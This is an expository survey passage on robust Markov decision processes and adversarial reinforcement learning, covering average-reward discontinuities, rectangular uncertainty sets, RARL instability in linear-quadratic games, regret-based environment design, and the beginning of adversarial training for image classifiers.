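Some systems, such as queues and warehouses, are meant to run indefinitely, and their operators may care as much about next year as about today. Researchers study these systems using the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. If every reward is between 0 and 1, so is the average, but it can still jump as the uncertainty set grows.

Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which a state with no reward leads, with probability ε per step, to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for ever. The long-run average reward is 1 for any positive ε, because the process eventually reaches the second state and the wait doesn't affect the average, but it is 0 when ε is zero, because the process never gets there.

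Discounting smooths the jump. Multiplying the discounted return by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as the long-run average and, in this example, gives γε/(1 − γ + γε).

| Chance ε per step | Long-run average | Normalised return, γ = 0.99 | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 10 steps |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 100 steps |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.09 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

If the nominal chance is 0.1 and nature may lower it by up to ρ, the worst-case average is 1 for every ρ below 0.1 and 0 once ρ reaches 0.1. The average doesn't show that the jump is near, but the worst-case expected wait does, because it is 1/(0.1 − ρ) and is already 100 steps at ρ = 0.09.

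The worst-case long-run average can also jump as soon as the radius is above zero. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, and its nominal model allows no permanent failure. If the uncertainty set includes a permanent failure chance of 0.0001 per step, the worst-case average falls from 1 to 0. If no policy can lower that chance, all policies have the same worst-case average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the worst-case normalised return falls only to 0.99.

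*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a fixed uncertainty set, the normalised robust return approaches the robust average as γ approaches 1, and that the optimal policies for a large enough γ are also optimal for the average. But how large γ must be depends on the slowest transition in the set. At ε = 0.001, γ = 0.9999 gives a normalised return of 0.91, compared with the 0.09 in the table.

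Jumps also mean that nature may have no worst model. Suppose the starting state gives a reward of 1 per step and nature chooses a number x between 0 and 0.5. At each step, the process moves to a permanent reward of 1 with probability x² and to a permanent reward of 0 with probability x. The long-run average is x/(1 + x) when x is positive, but it is 1 when x is zero, because the process then stays in the starting state. Nature can therefore bring the average arbitrarily close to 0 but can't reach it. Even so, Wang and Atia extend earlier results to show that one fixed policy is optimal for the decision-maker from every starting state if the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular, closed and bounded.

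### When the average is the same from every state

Many methods for average rewards look for a single average g that holds from every starting state. They solve

g + u(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + min over p in P(s, a) of p·u },

where differences in u, called the bias, measure how much total reward one starting state is worth compared with another. In the first example this equation has no solution once the set includes ε = 0. The average is then 0 from the first state and 1 from the second, so no single g fits both.

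Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, give two conditions, either of which ensures that the equation has a solution. Both require a process to be weakly communicating, which means that the player in control can get from any state to any other, apart from states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. The first condition is that every model in the set is weakly communicating for the decision-maker. The second is that the process is weakly communicating for nature whatever fixed policy the decision-maker follows. The sets of choices must also be closed and bounded, and the first condition requires them to be convex as well. When the equation has a solution, a policy without memory achieves g even against an opponent that remembers the full history.

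Checking every model in a set is rarely practical. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition on the models into a limit on the radius. They start from a weakly communicating nominal model whose smallest positive transition probability is p. For a KL ball around each transition law, it is enough that

ρ < log(1/(1 − p)).

The limit is the smallest divergence at which nature can remove a transition. To rule out a move of probability p, nature scales up all the other probabilities by 1/(1 − p), which gives a divergence of log(1/(1 − p)). Below that radius, every possible move stays possible and the process still communicates. The limit is 0.105 for p = 0.1 and about 0.001 for p = 0.001. In the first example with a nominal ε of 0.1, the worst-case average is 1 from both states when the radius is below 0.105. At 0.105, nature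 can remove the transition, and the worst-case average from the first state falls to 0.

Lu and colleagues' limit is p/k for the polynomial divergences with exponent k described in the section on probability distributions. This is slightly stricter than necessary. At k = 2 and p = 0.1, the limit is 0.05, while removing the move takes a budget of 0.056. If nature has one pooled budget for all the actions in a state, the limits shrink in proportion to the number of actions, because nature can use the whole budget on one action.

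For total variation and Wasserstein balls, Lu and colleagues show that any positive radius is enough, even if the nominal model isn't weakly communicating. Nature can create moves that the nominal model rules out, connecting states that were separate. In the first example, a total variation ball of radius ρ lets nature lower the chance of reaching the paying state to 0.1 − ρ and send the process back from it with probability ρ. The long-run average from either state is 1 − 10ρ for ρ up to 0.1, so it falls steadily as ρ grows instead of jumping.

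Lu and colleagues' result guarantees that the equation above has a solution, but the resulting constant average may still not help the decision-maker choose between policies. For a contamination set, the equation gives g = δ·min w, where w now solves the ordinary problem with discount factor 1 − δ. If the nominal model has a permanent state with zero reward, min w is zero, and so is g for every positive δ and every policy. A total variation ball of radius δ contains the contamination set, so it has the same problem.

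The conditions also allow very slow problems. The number of observations in Lu and colleagues' bound grows with the square of the bias span, the largest difference in u between two states. For total variation the span is at most 1/ρ, so the bound grows as the radius shrinks. For KL balls the span can grow exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and p = 0.1, their construction gives a model whose span is at least 1.1 billion for every sufficiently small radius.

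The experiments used a three-state model, with up to 100,000 observations for each state and action and 30 trials per sample size. The error in the estimated average fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, as the theory predicts. The KL radius was 0.01, but the limits for their models start at 0.11. The experiments therefore confirm this rate well inside the permitted range but don't test what happens near its edge.

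When the average does depend on the starting state, Wang and Atia replace the single equation with two. Nature first picks the laws that lead to the lowest long-run average, and the decision-maker picks the actions that make this lowest average as high as possible. Both players then use immediate rewards and bias to choose among the options that tie on the average. Any finite solution gives the correct averages and an optimal policy. A solution exists, for example, when every set P(s, a) is a polytope (a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities).

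### Reaching a goal

In a goal-reaching problem, also called a stochastic shortest path problem, each step incurs a cost until the decision-maker reaches a goal. A policy is proper if it is certain to reach the goal eventually. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) notes that if every step has a positive cost, each improper policy has an infinite expected cost from some state. The robust problem therefore breaks down when no policy is proper under every model in the uncertainty set, because every policy then has an infinite worst-case expected cost from some state.

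The waiting times in the earlier table give an example. If each step reaches the goal with a nominal probability of 0.1, the worst-case expected number of steps is 1/(0.1 − ρ). It doubles from 10 to 20 at ρ = 0.05, is 100 at ρ = 0.09 and becomes infinite at ρ = 0.1. If there is also a detour that reaches the goal in exactly 30 steps under every model, the decision-maker switches to it when ρ passes 0.067, so the worst case never exceeds 30 steps.

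If the set lets nature disturb the detour too, even a small radius can greatly increase the expected cost. Suppose that at each of the 30 steps nature can send her back to the start with probability δ. The expected cost of the detour is then ((1 − δ)^(−30) − 1)/δ, or about 226 at δ = 0.1. This is finite for every δ below 1, but if nature can send her to a permanent trap instead, the cost is infinite for every positive δ.

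*Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2016) treats the extreme case in which nature picks the next node of a network, without probabilities, from a list that depends on the decision-maker's choice. A policy is proper if the links that nature might use contain no cycle, because nature could otherwise keep the decision-maker on the cycle for ever. A KL problem also reduces to this case once the radius is large enough for nature to force any possible move.

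In the penalty form, the problem breaks down at a specific value of the penalty weight θ. In the first goal-reaching example without the detour, nature incurs a penalty of θ·log(1/0.9), or 0.105θ, for each step it blocks arrival, and each blocked step adds 1 to the decision-maker's cost. If θ is below 9.49, nature gains from blocking at every step. The exponential formula from the section on probability distributions gives the same threshold. Under that formula, the penalised cost is 13.4 for θ = 20, 30.3 for θ = 10, and infinite for θ of 9.49 or less.

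Replacing the chance of arrival with a discount factor removes this breakdown point. With γ = 0.9 and no goal, the discounted cost is exactly 10 whatever the transitions are. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) makes the general point that discounting and random stopping are interchangeable for averages but not for risk-averse objectives.

### How rectangularity enlarges the set

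Modellers usually choose a rectangular set to make the problem solvable, even when the errors in different states have a common cause. Derman, Mann and colleagues illustrate the consequence with chess in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019). If a player has several models of her opponent's style and prepares for the worst of them in each position separately, she guards against a combination of replies that no single opponent would play.

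One of Grand-Clément's examples has a starting state with two actions. Each action leads to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0, and the process then returns to the start. The first action leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Suppose p is either 0 or 1, so exactly one action leads to the good state.

The same uncertainty about p gives different guarantees depending on what nature may vary. An (s, a)-rectangular set treats the two actions separately, so it includes a model in which both lead to the bad state, and the worst-case average is 0 for every policy. A less restrictive assumption, s-rectangularity, keeps the link between actions in the same state but lets nature choose again in different states or at each visit. The decision-maker can then guarantee an average of 0.25 by tossing a coin to choose between the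 actions. If p is fixed permanently, she can guarantee 0.5 by trying one action, seeing where it leads, and then always using the right one.

The largest of these guarantees requires memory, as did the controller in the control section that learned the strength of its correction. Wang and Si show that when nature must commit to one model but the decision-maker can remember, the robust Bellman equation may understate what she can achieve. Even when nature doesn't have to commit to one model, Grand-Clément and two co-authors show in *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) that an optimal policy for the long-run average may not exist under s-rectangular sets.

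Links across states matter just as much. On a journey through ten states, for example, suppose a traveller passes each state safely with probability 0.99, or 0.8 if nature interferes there. The nominal chance of completing the journey is 90%. A rectangular set lets nature interfere everywhere, which lowers the chance to 11%. If nature can interfere in only one state, the chance is 73%. "Lightning does not strike twice", a 2012 paper by Mannor, Mebel and Xu, proposed a limit of this kind, which works much like Bertsimas and Sim's budget Γ.

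Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that the statistically best sets are often not rectangular. With plenty of data, the smallest confidence region for all the transition laws together is an ellipsoid, which limits their combined error. Running the usual Bellman method on such a set solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. The guarantee remains valid, but the policy is more cautious than it needs to be given the data.

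### Confidence regions and Bayesian sets

Even a rectangular set can be far larger than it needs to be. The usual way to construct one is to ask for a confidence region around each estimated transition law. In *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) give the standard radius, based on Hoeffding's inequality, as

√( (2/n) · log(SA·2^S/α) ),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, n the number of observations for each state and action, and α the permitted chance of error. It measures the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which can never exceed 2.

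With 100 states, 4 actions and 95% confidence, the radius is above 2 if there are 39 or fewer observations for each state and action. The set then contains every transition law, and the robust policy depends only on immediate rewards. To reduce the radius to 0.2, which still lets nature move a tenth of the probability, the modeller needs about 3,900 observations for each state and action. With 10 states, she needs about 680. More states require more data because the formula allows for errors in every direction, and the number of directions grows quickly with the number of states.

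In their first improvement, Russel and Petrik update a prior over transition laws with the data, then take the smallest ball around the average law that contains the true law with the required posterior probability. Their second method, RSVF, does not require the set to contain the true law. The decision-maker needs only a guaranteed return that is unlikely to exceed the true one. If she already knew the value of each next state, a set with a single law would be enough, provided that the average next-state value under that law was a sufficiently cautious estimate. The true law would almost certainly lie outside this set.

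In practice the values depend on the set, so RSVF alternates between computing values and building sets. It computes values for the average model, builds a set that is safe for those values, and solves the robust problem. If the set is not safe for the new values, RSVF adds them to a list and builds a set that is safe for everything on the list. This loop may not finish, but the user can stop it when its guarantee becomes worse than that of the ordinary Bayesian set.

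Russel and Petrik tested the methods on problems with a single decision state and on a model of an invasive species, in which a land manager decides at each step whether to apply a control measure. They measured the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return under the true model. On the species model, the Hoeffding sets were very conservative, the Bayesian sets were somewhat less so, and RSVF's guarantees were almost twice as tight as those of the Bayesian sets. Planning with the average model gave the smallest gap in the single-state tests but provided no meaningful safety.

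The guarantees were allowed to fail 5% of the time, but none of the robust methods' guarantees failed on the invasive-species model, so even RSVF's sets were too large. Russel and Petrik attribute this to rectangularity, approximations in building the sets, and the union bound, which splits the permitted 5% equally among all states and actions. The tests used simulated data from a known model and, for the invasive species, an informative prior. They therefore show how much good prior knowledge can tighten a guarantee, but not what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

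Derman, Mann and colleagues update a Bayesian uncertainty set while the system runs. New observations move its centre, but the radius stays fixed because re-optimising it each time would be too slow. They report that the method balances caution and performance better than existing robust methods with fixed sets, and adapts faster when the dynamics change. Because the radius doesn't shrink as data accumulate, the method can't correct a set that is too large, though it can correct one that is badly placed.

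### The price of avoiding rectangular sets

A modeller who keeps the original, non-rectangular set faces much harder computations. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites a proof that a Bellman-type equation for evaluating policies exists only if the set is s-rectangular. Without such an equation, a program can't work state by state. Li and colleagues note that when linear and convex quadratic constraints define an s-rectangular set, the time needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without rectangularity, just finding the worst case of a single given policy is strongly NP-hard, even if the constraints are linear. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

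The problem remains hard when the horizon is finite. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studies problems with a fixed number of steps in which nature commits to its choice at the start. Finding the best randomised policy is again NP-hard, and a method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

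Li, Kuhn and Sutter offer three algorithms. The first uses a slow random search to find a policy's true worst case. The second is a fast approximation whose error grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular. The third improves the policy itself and comes within a tolerance ε of the best in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of ten can therefore take 10,000 times as many iterations, each of which requires a worst-case evaluation.

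Long-run averages may offer a way around this if nature must choose one model and keep it. The decision-maker can then learn the model as she goes, and the reward she loses while learning disappears from the average, provided that no early mistake is irreversible. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies such policies without assuming rectangularity. The paper also defines a transient value, the cumulative difference between a policy's expected rewards and the optimal average, because the average does not reflect what happens in a finite period. Two policies with the same guaranteed average can have very different transient values, as a wait of 10 steps and a wait of 1,000 steps did in the first example.

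## Reinforcement learning against a trained adversary

The methods in the previous section need an explicit set of transition laws. In reinforcement learning, a program usually has only a simulator and improves its policy by trial and error, so it can't look up the worst model in a set. Researchers have instead trained a second program, the adversary, to find it. This makes large problems manageable, but training can then collapse even when the worst-case problem has a good solution.

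### An adversary that pushes the robot

The best-known version is RARL, which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues proposed in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They wanted policies trained in a simulator to work in the real world, where masses and friction differ from the simulated ones. They reasoned that these differences act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion wherever the robot touches the ground.

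One program, the protagonist, controls the robot's joints. A second, the adversary, pushes on points the researchers chose, such as the foot of a hopping robot or the torso and both feet of a running one. At each step, both observe the same state and choose their actions. The protagonist then receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r.

The protagonist and the adversary take turns learning. While the adversary's policy stays fixed, the protagonist plays a batch of episodes, updates its policy and repeats this for a set number of rounds. Then the protagonist's policy stays fixed while the adversary learns in the same way. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that always faced the same opponent might learn to counter only that opponent. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary learned to push a tilted pole further over. When the pole was upright and the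 cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of motion, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath.

In RARL, the researchers cap the adversary's force instead of penalising it. The cap acts as the radius of the uncertainty set, and a cap of zero gives ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from completing its task. Every policy then fails, so the solution is uninformative, although the worst-case reward may still be finite. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes tuning the cap by hand until the protagonist gets enough adversarial practice but can still perform as well as before.

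Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task. On the four tasks harder than balancing a pole, RARL had a higher average reward than ordinary training even without any disturbance. RARL's best single policy scored higher than ordinary training's best for the running robot (5,444 against 5,093) and the walking robot (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower for the swimmer (354 against 358) and the hopper (3,590 against 3,614). RARL policies also coped better when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction, which supports the idea that forces can stand in for modelling errors.

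The method aims for a saddle point between the two policies. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that such a point is typically hard to find because the reward is neither convex nor concave in the policies' parameters.

### Missing a solution that exists

Tamer Başar, whose work on H-infinity games appeared in the control section, later studied RARL on linear problems with quadratic costs, where the right answer can be calculated. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) give the following one-dimensional example:

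next state = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, cost per step = x² + u² − 2.07w².

The protagonist chooses the control u = −Kx and the adversary chooses the disturbance w = −Lx, so learning means adjusting the two numbers K and L. The penalty weight θ is 2.07. A saddle point exists at K = −5.50 and L = 0.88. (K is negative because a positive u pushes the state down.)

The adversary has a finite best reply to K essentially only if the squared H-infinity norm under K is below θ. Zhang and colleagues call such a K robustly stabilising. The values below follow from the example's numbers.

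| K | Growth factor without disturbances | Squared H-infinity norm | Finite worst case at θ = 2.07? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 3.64 | no |
| −5.5 | 0.23 | 1.17 | yes |
| −6 | 0 | 0.83 | yes |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 1.88 | yes |
| −7 | −0.45 | 3.72 | no |

Without an adversary, any K between −8.22 and −3.78 brings the state to zero. Only values between about −6.66 and −4.95 also have a finite worst case, so a policy that works well without an adversary can be a bad starting point for training against one.

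Zhang and colleagues started one run at K = −4.6 with no disturbance, then let the adversary improve L while K stayed fixed. L rose steadily until the system became unstable, even with a tiny step size. To stop the state from shrinking, the adversary needs a disturbance 2.47 times the size of the state. This disturbance incurs a penalty of 12.6x² per step, but the protagonist's cost is 22.2x². The adversary therefore gains 9.5x² at every step for as long as the state persists, so it has no best reply.

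Starting from a robustly stabilising controller isn't enough either. At K = −6.6 the adversary has a best reply, L = −2.56, which it found within 100 updates in the simulation. But when the protagonist then improved K against that fixed L, the system again became unstable. This time the protagonist could lower its total cost without limit by letting the state persist, instead of driving it to zero as a controller should. This is possible because the fixed adversary incurs a penalty of 13.6x² at every step, whereas holding the state constant adds only 9.6x² to the protagonist's cost.

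Both runs fail at θ = 2.07, even though the worst-case problem has a solution there. No algorithm could help below the breakdown point, θ = 0.83. In a linear problem, an engineer can tell whether the algorithm failed or no solution exists by calculating the smallest achievable H-infinity norm. There is usually no such calculation for a neural network controlling a walking robot, and a collapsed training run may look the same in both cases. Weakening the adversary can fix either one, so a successful run with a weaker adversary doesn't show which caused the collapse.

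The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues recommend starts from a robustly stabilising K and changes it by a limited amount at each step. Before each step, the adversary finds its best reply to the current K. Zhang and colleagues prove that K then stays robustly stabilising and converges to the saddle point. With the largest steps their proof allows, K moves from −6.6 to −5.78 and then to −5.52, already close to the solution. RARL failed because it optimised K fully against a reply that was only right for the old K.

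Other update orders have no such proof. In simulations from robustly stabilising starts, alternating single updates worked well, and so did updating both players simultaneously with the same step size. The investor's simultaneous updates in the first section spiralled outwards, but her game had no squared terms to pull the players back. Some runs with several adversary updates per protagonist update failed even from a robustly stabilising start. This matters in practice because that ratio is a common tuning choice. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), for instance, compares methods with ratios of one and three. From other starts, the simulations converged only sometimes, and Zhang and colleagues leave open which starting policies these simpler schemes need.

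They also propose a way to repair a bad initial K. A program makes small changes to K, estimates how each affects the H-infinity norm, and moves K in the direction that lowers the norm until K is robustly stabilising. After this repair, the run that began at K = −4.6 quickly reached the saddle point with alternating single updates. The repair requires an estimate of the norm and an initial policy that at least keeps the system stable without disturbances.

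These results assume linear dynamics, and the failures occurred even though the program had exact gradients. Zhang and colleagues expect estimates from sampled data to make the instability worse. Their adversary also has a penalty instead of the force limit used in RARL. A limit prevents infinitely large pushes, but if the system is easy to topple, an adversary with even a modest limit can end every episode early.

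### Restraining the adversary

Toppling an unstable system is often much easier to learn than balancing it. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, therefore restrain both programs during training. They train an additional network F, which plays a role similar to stored energy, and require that on average

F(next state) − F(state) ≤ ½(λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖),

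where ‖w‖ is the size of the disturbance, ‖r‖ is the size of the reward signal and λ limits how strongly disturbances can affect that signal. Each program's objective then loses a multiple of the left-hand side minus the right-hand side. For the protagonist, this adds an incentive to stabilise the robot. For the adversary, it discourages changes that would destabilise the robot.

Zhai and colleagues tested the policies on 100 combinations of masses for two body parts, with each mass ranging from a tenth of its normal value to nearly double. The table gives the number of combinations in which a method's policies failed less than 2% of the time, averaged over seven training runs. The "random masses" method trains policies directly on the masses used in the test.

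| Task | Ordinary training | Random masses | RARL | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 59.2 | 78.0 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| Double pendulum | 36.3 | 33.3 | 40.6 | 44.1 |
| Running robot | 66.7 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 22.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

The constraint improves on RARL by 18 combinations for the hopper and by three to five for the others. The researchers also tested the effect of the uncertainty set's size more directly, by raising the adversary's force limit from 1.3 to 5.8. Once the limit passed a certain level, RARL's performance dropped sharply on both pendulum tasks, and RARL no longer learned a stable policy. With the constraint, training tolerated stronger adversaries. The limit made little difference to the running robot, which is hard to topple. Results for the hopper went up and down under both methods, perhaps because a higher limit doesn't guarantee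 that the adversary learns to use it well.

The theory behind the constraint is weaker than these results. Zhai and colleagues prove that the inequality limits the effect of disturbances if F is never negative and stays within fixed multiples of the reward. In practice they train F to match the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Advantages average to zero, so unless they are all zero, some are negative, contrary to the proof's assumption about F. The reward also replaces the error signal that H-infinity control is designed to keep small, but the protagonist aims to maximise its reward.

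They then put a policy trained in simulation on a real quadcopter, which flew through two racing gates with no load and with loads of 63 and 99 grams. The policy had smaller tracking errors than a standard controller in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32) but a larger one in yaw (0.07 against 0.05). They didn't fly a RARL policy, so the flights show that the method transfers to hardware but not that the constraint was the reason.

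In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) change the adversary's objective to maximising the ratio J₁/J₂, where J₁ is the discounted accumulated cost and J₂ is the discounted accumulated squared size of the disturbances. Taking the logarithm gives ln J₁ − ln J₂, so a change in the adversary's policy is worthwhile only if it raises J₁ by a larger percentage than J₂.

In a linear system that starts at rest, making a disturbance ten times larger multiplies both J₁ and J₂ by a hundred. An adversary that maximises J₁ therefore gains from larger disturbances, but one that maximises the ratio J₁/J₂ does not, because the ratio stays the same. The ratio works like a penalty form with θ automatically set to the current cost per unit of disturbance energy. The protagonist's updates change in step size but not in direction.

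If the system doesn't start at rest, however, the adversary can maximise the ratio by doing almost nothing. In the worked example from the control section, the policy u = −x has a cost of 2x² + 2E when the disturbances have total energy E. The ratio is 2 + 2x²/E, which is largest when E is close to zero. Lee and Lee add 1 to each denominator in their updates to keep the division stable. When both totals are small, this makes the method behave roughly like a penalty form with θ = 1, which weakens the adversary's incentive to do nothing. They state that their method has no formal H-infinity guarantee.

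Each method was trained 20 times with different random seeds, and the policies were tested against a constant sideways force. These are the average costs for a double pendulum.

| Test force | Ratio method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces in training) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces in training) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, the double pendulum fell in 8% of episodes under the ratio method, compared with at least 54% under the main alternatives. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's training limit of 5, it fell in 78%. When the researchers changed the masses instead, the ratio method performed best in eight of nine combinations, but its average performance over all nine wasn't statistically distinguishable from that of training with random forces.

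The advantage disappeared on a single pendulum, where a fall doesn't end the episode. The ratio method's cost was 1.91 without any test force, compared with 0.59 for RARL, and 34.1 at a force of 6, compared with 28.5. Restraining the adversary seems to help most when an unrestrained one would ruin training, and can make the policy worse otherwise. The test forces were constant, so these experiments don't measure the worst case.

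### Adversaries that build impossible tasks

An adversary can also design the environment in which the protagonist trains. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes maze experiments in which the adversary places the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time. An adversary trying to minimise the protagonist's return does best by walling off the goal. Every policy then scores zero, so the worst-case criterion can't rank them and the protagonist has nothing to learn from.

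It is often hard to specify which environments are impossible, so the researcher cannot easily ban them. Dennis and colleagues instead replace the return with regret, the gap between the protagonist's return in an environment and the best return any policy could achieve there. In a maze with no route to the goal, both returns are zero, so the regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing from building it. The adversary scores highly only if it builds a maze where another policy could do much better than the protagonist.

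In a small example of theirs, one policy has a payoff of 0 in each of two environments, and another has a payoff of 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximising the worst payoff selects the first policy, which never achieves anything, because 0 is more than −1. Minimising the largest regret selects the second, useful policy, because its largest regret is only 1, compared with 100 for the first.

Dennis and colleagues prove a general version for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. They assume that the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of rewards within either category, and that some policy succeeds at every solvable task. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while failing a solvable task gives a regret at least as large as the gap. A policy that minimises the largest regret must therefore succeed at every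 solvable task.

Calculating regret exactly would require the best policy for each environment. The PAIRED algorithm instead estimates regret by training a third program, the antagonist, on the same environments. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt every maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. If faster solutions score higher, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so it has to build harder mazes as the protagonist improves.

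The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the antagonist performs. A solvable maze that neither program has learned to solve scores zero, just like an impossible one. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible, the protagonist minimises its largest regret, but they don't prove that training reaches such an equilibrium.

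In the experiments, PAIRED's mazes gradually became longer and more complex. An adversary that minimised the return did no better than random mazes at teaching the protagonist to solve longer ones, even when the researchers trained populations of adversaries and protagonists. They then tested the protagonists on mazes designed by hand, with 50 attempts per method on each. On two difficult mazes, protagonists trained with PAIRED did much better than the others but still failed most attempts. They solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for those trained against the return-minimising adversary and none for those trained on random mazes. On the other maze, they succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two groups in none.

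Another test used a hopping robot like RARL's, with an adversary that added torque to each joint. Over the first 300 rounds, the researchers raised the adversary's torque limit from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. The return-minimising adversary then drove the reward to zero for the rest of training. Against PAIRED's adversary, which had the same physical power, the task stayed solvable and the final policy coped better with changes in force and mass. The uncertainty set was the same in both cases, so the collapse depended on the adversary's objective and not only on the size of the set.

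### When the largest regret can't fall any further

Minimax regret works best when one policy can be optimal in every environment, because the largest regret can then fall to zero. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe what happens when no policy can. Suppose two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. Its best option is to toss a coin, for an average reward of 0. A policy that knew the correct side would get 1, so the regret is 1 in both mazes, and any other policy has a higher regret in one of them.

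The set can also include ordinary mazes that pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An agent that tosses a coin in the T-mazes has a regret of 1 there and at most 0.9 in the ordinary mazes, so it still minimises the largest regret even if it fails every ordinary maze. The adversary maximises regret, so it keeps choosing the two T-mazes equally often, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. The agent may never practise the ordinary mazes, which it could have learned to solve.

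Worst-case regret is also uninformative when the training set includes a few environments whose regret can't be reduced. An agent that solves every ordinary maze then scores the same as one that solves none. Adding environments to make an agent more capable can therefore stop it from learning those where it could still improve.

Beukman and colleagues address this in stages. They first find a policy that minimises the largest regret and note which environments the adversary chose. They then fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that could arise in those environments and minimise the largest regret over the remaining ones. They repeat this until the adversaries have chosen every environment. In the example, the agent keeps tossing a coin in the T-mazes and learns to solve the ordinary mazes. The method resembles lexicographic maximin from the first section, which breaks ties by comparing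 the next-worst outcomes.

There is a proof that each step leaves the regret unchanged in the environments already covered and never raises the largest regret among the rest. The ReMiDi algorithm trains a new policy and a new adversary at each step. The agent uses an earlier policy whenever its observations so far could have come from an environment that policy covers, and the new policy otherwise. In experiments with high irreducible regret, learning stalled early under an ordinary regret-maximising adversary, while ReMiDi continued to learn and did significantly better.

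The proofs assume that every step reaches an equilibrium, which deep reinforcement learning can't guarantee. Beukman and colleagues also acknowledge that covering every environment is impractical. Fixing earlier behaviour can also prevent the agent from acting optimally elsewhere. If an ordinary maze looks exactly like a T-maze up to the first junction, the agent must toss a coin there too, even if turning left would always be right in the ordinary maze. Favouring either direction would raise its regret in one of the T-mazes above 1, however rare those mazes are in practice.

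## Adversarial training of image classifiers at large perturbation sizes

The adversaries in the previous section learned to push robots and build mazes. In image classification, nature alters the picture instead. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary neural network misclassify a picture with high confidence. Adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and co-authors put into its standard form in 2017, trains the network on the worst of these changes. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

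the average over i of { max of ℓ(x', yᵢ; θ) over all x' within ε of xᵢ },

where xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its correct class. The loss ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

The radius ε usually limits the change in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Most experiments use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.3, or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a radius of 8/255. A program can't check every permitted x', so it usually searches by projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in small steps that raise the loss and pulls them back whenever they leave the permitted range.

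The lowest achievable worst-case loss is at most log K at any perturbation radius, because a network can ignore its input and give each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The danger at a large radius is that no network does better than this, which makes the solution uninformative.

### Which features a linear model keeps

Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and feature i averages μᵢ in the first class and −μᵢ in the second. A linear classifier adds up the features with weights wᵢ and predicts the sign of the total. Its margin is y times that total, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Nature can shift each feature by up to ε, so the earlier formula for a box-shaped set gives the guaranteed average margin as the sum over all features of

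μᵢwᵢ − ε|wᵢ|.

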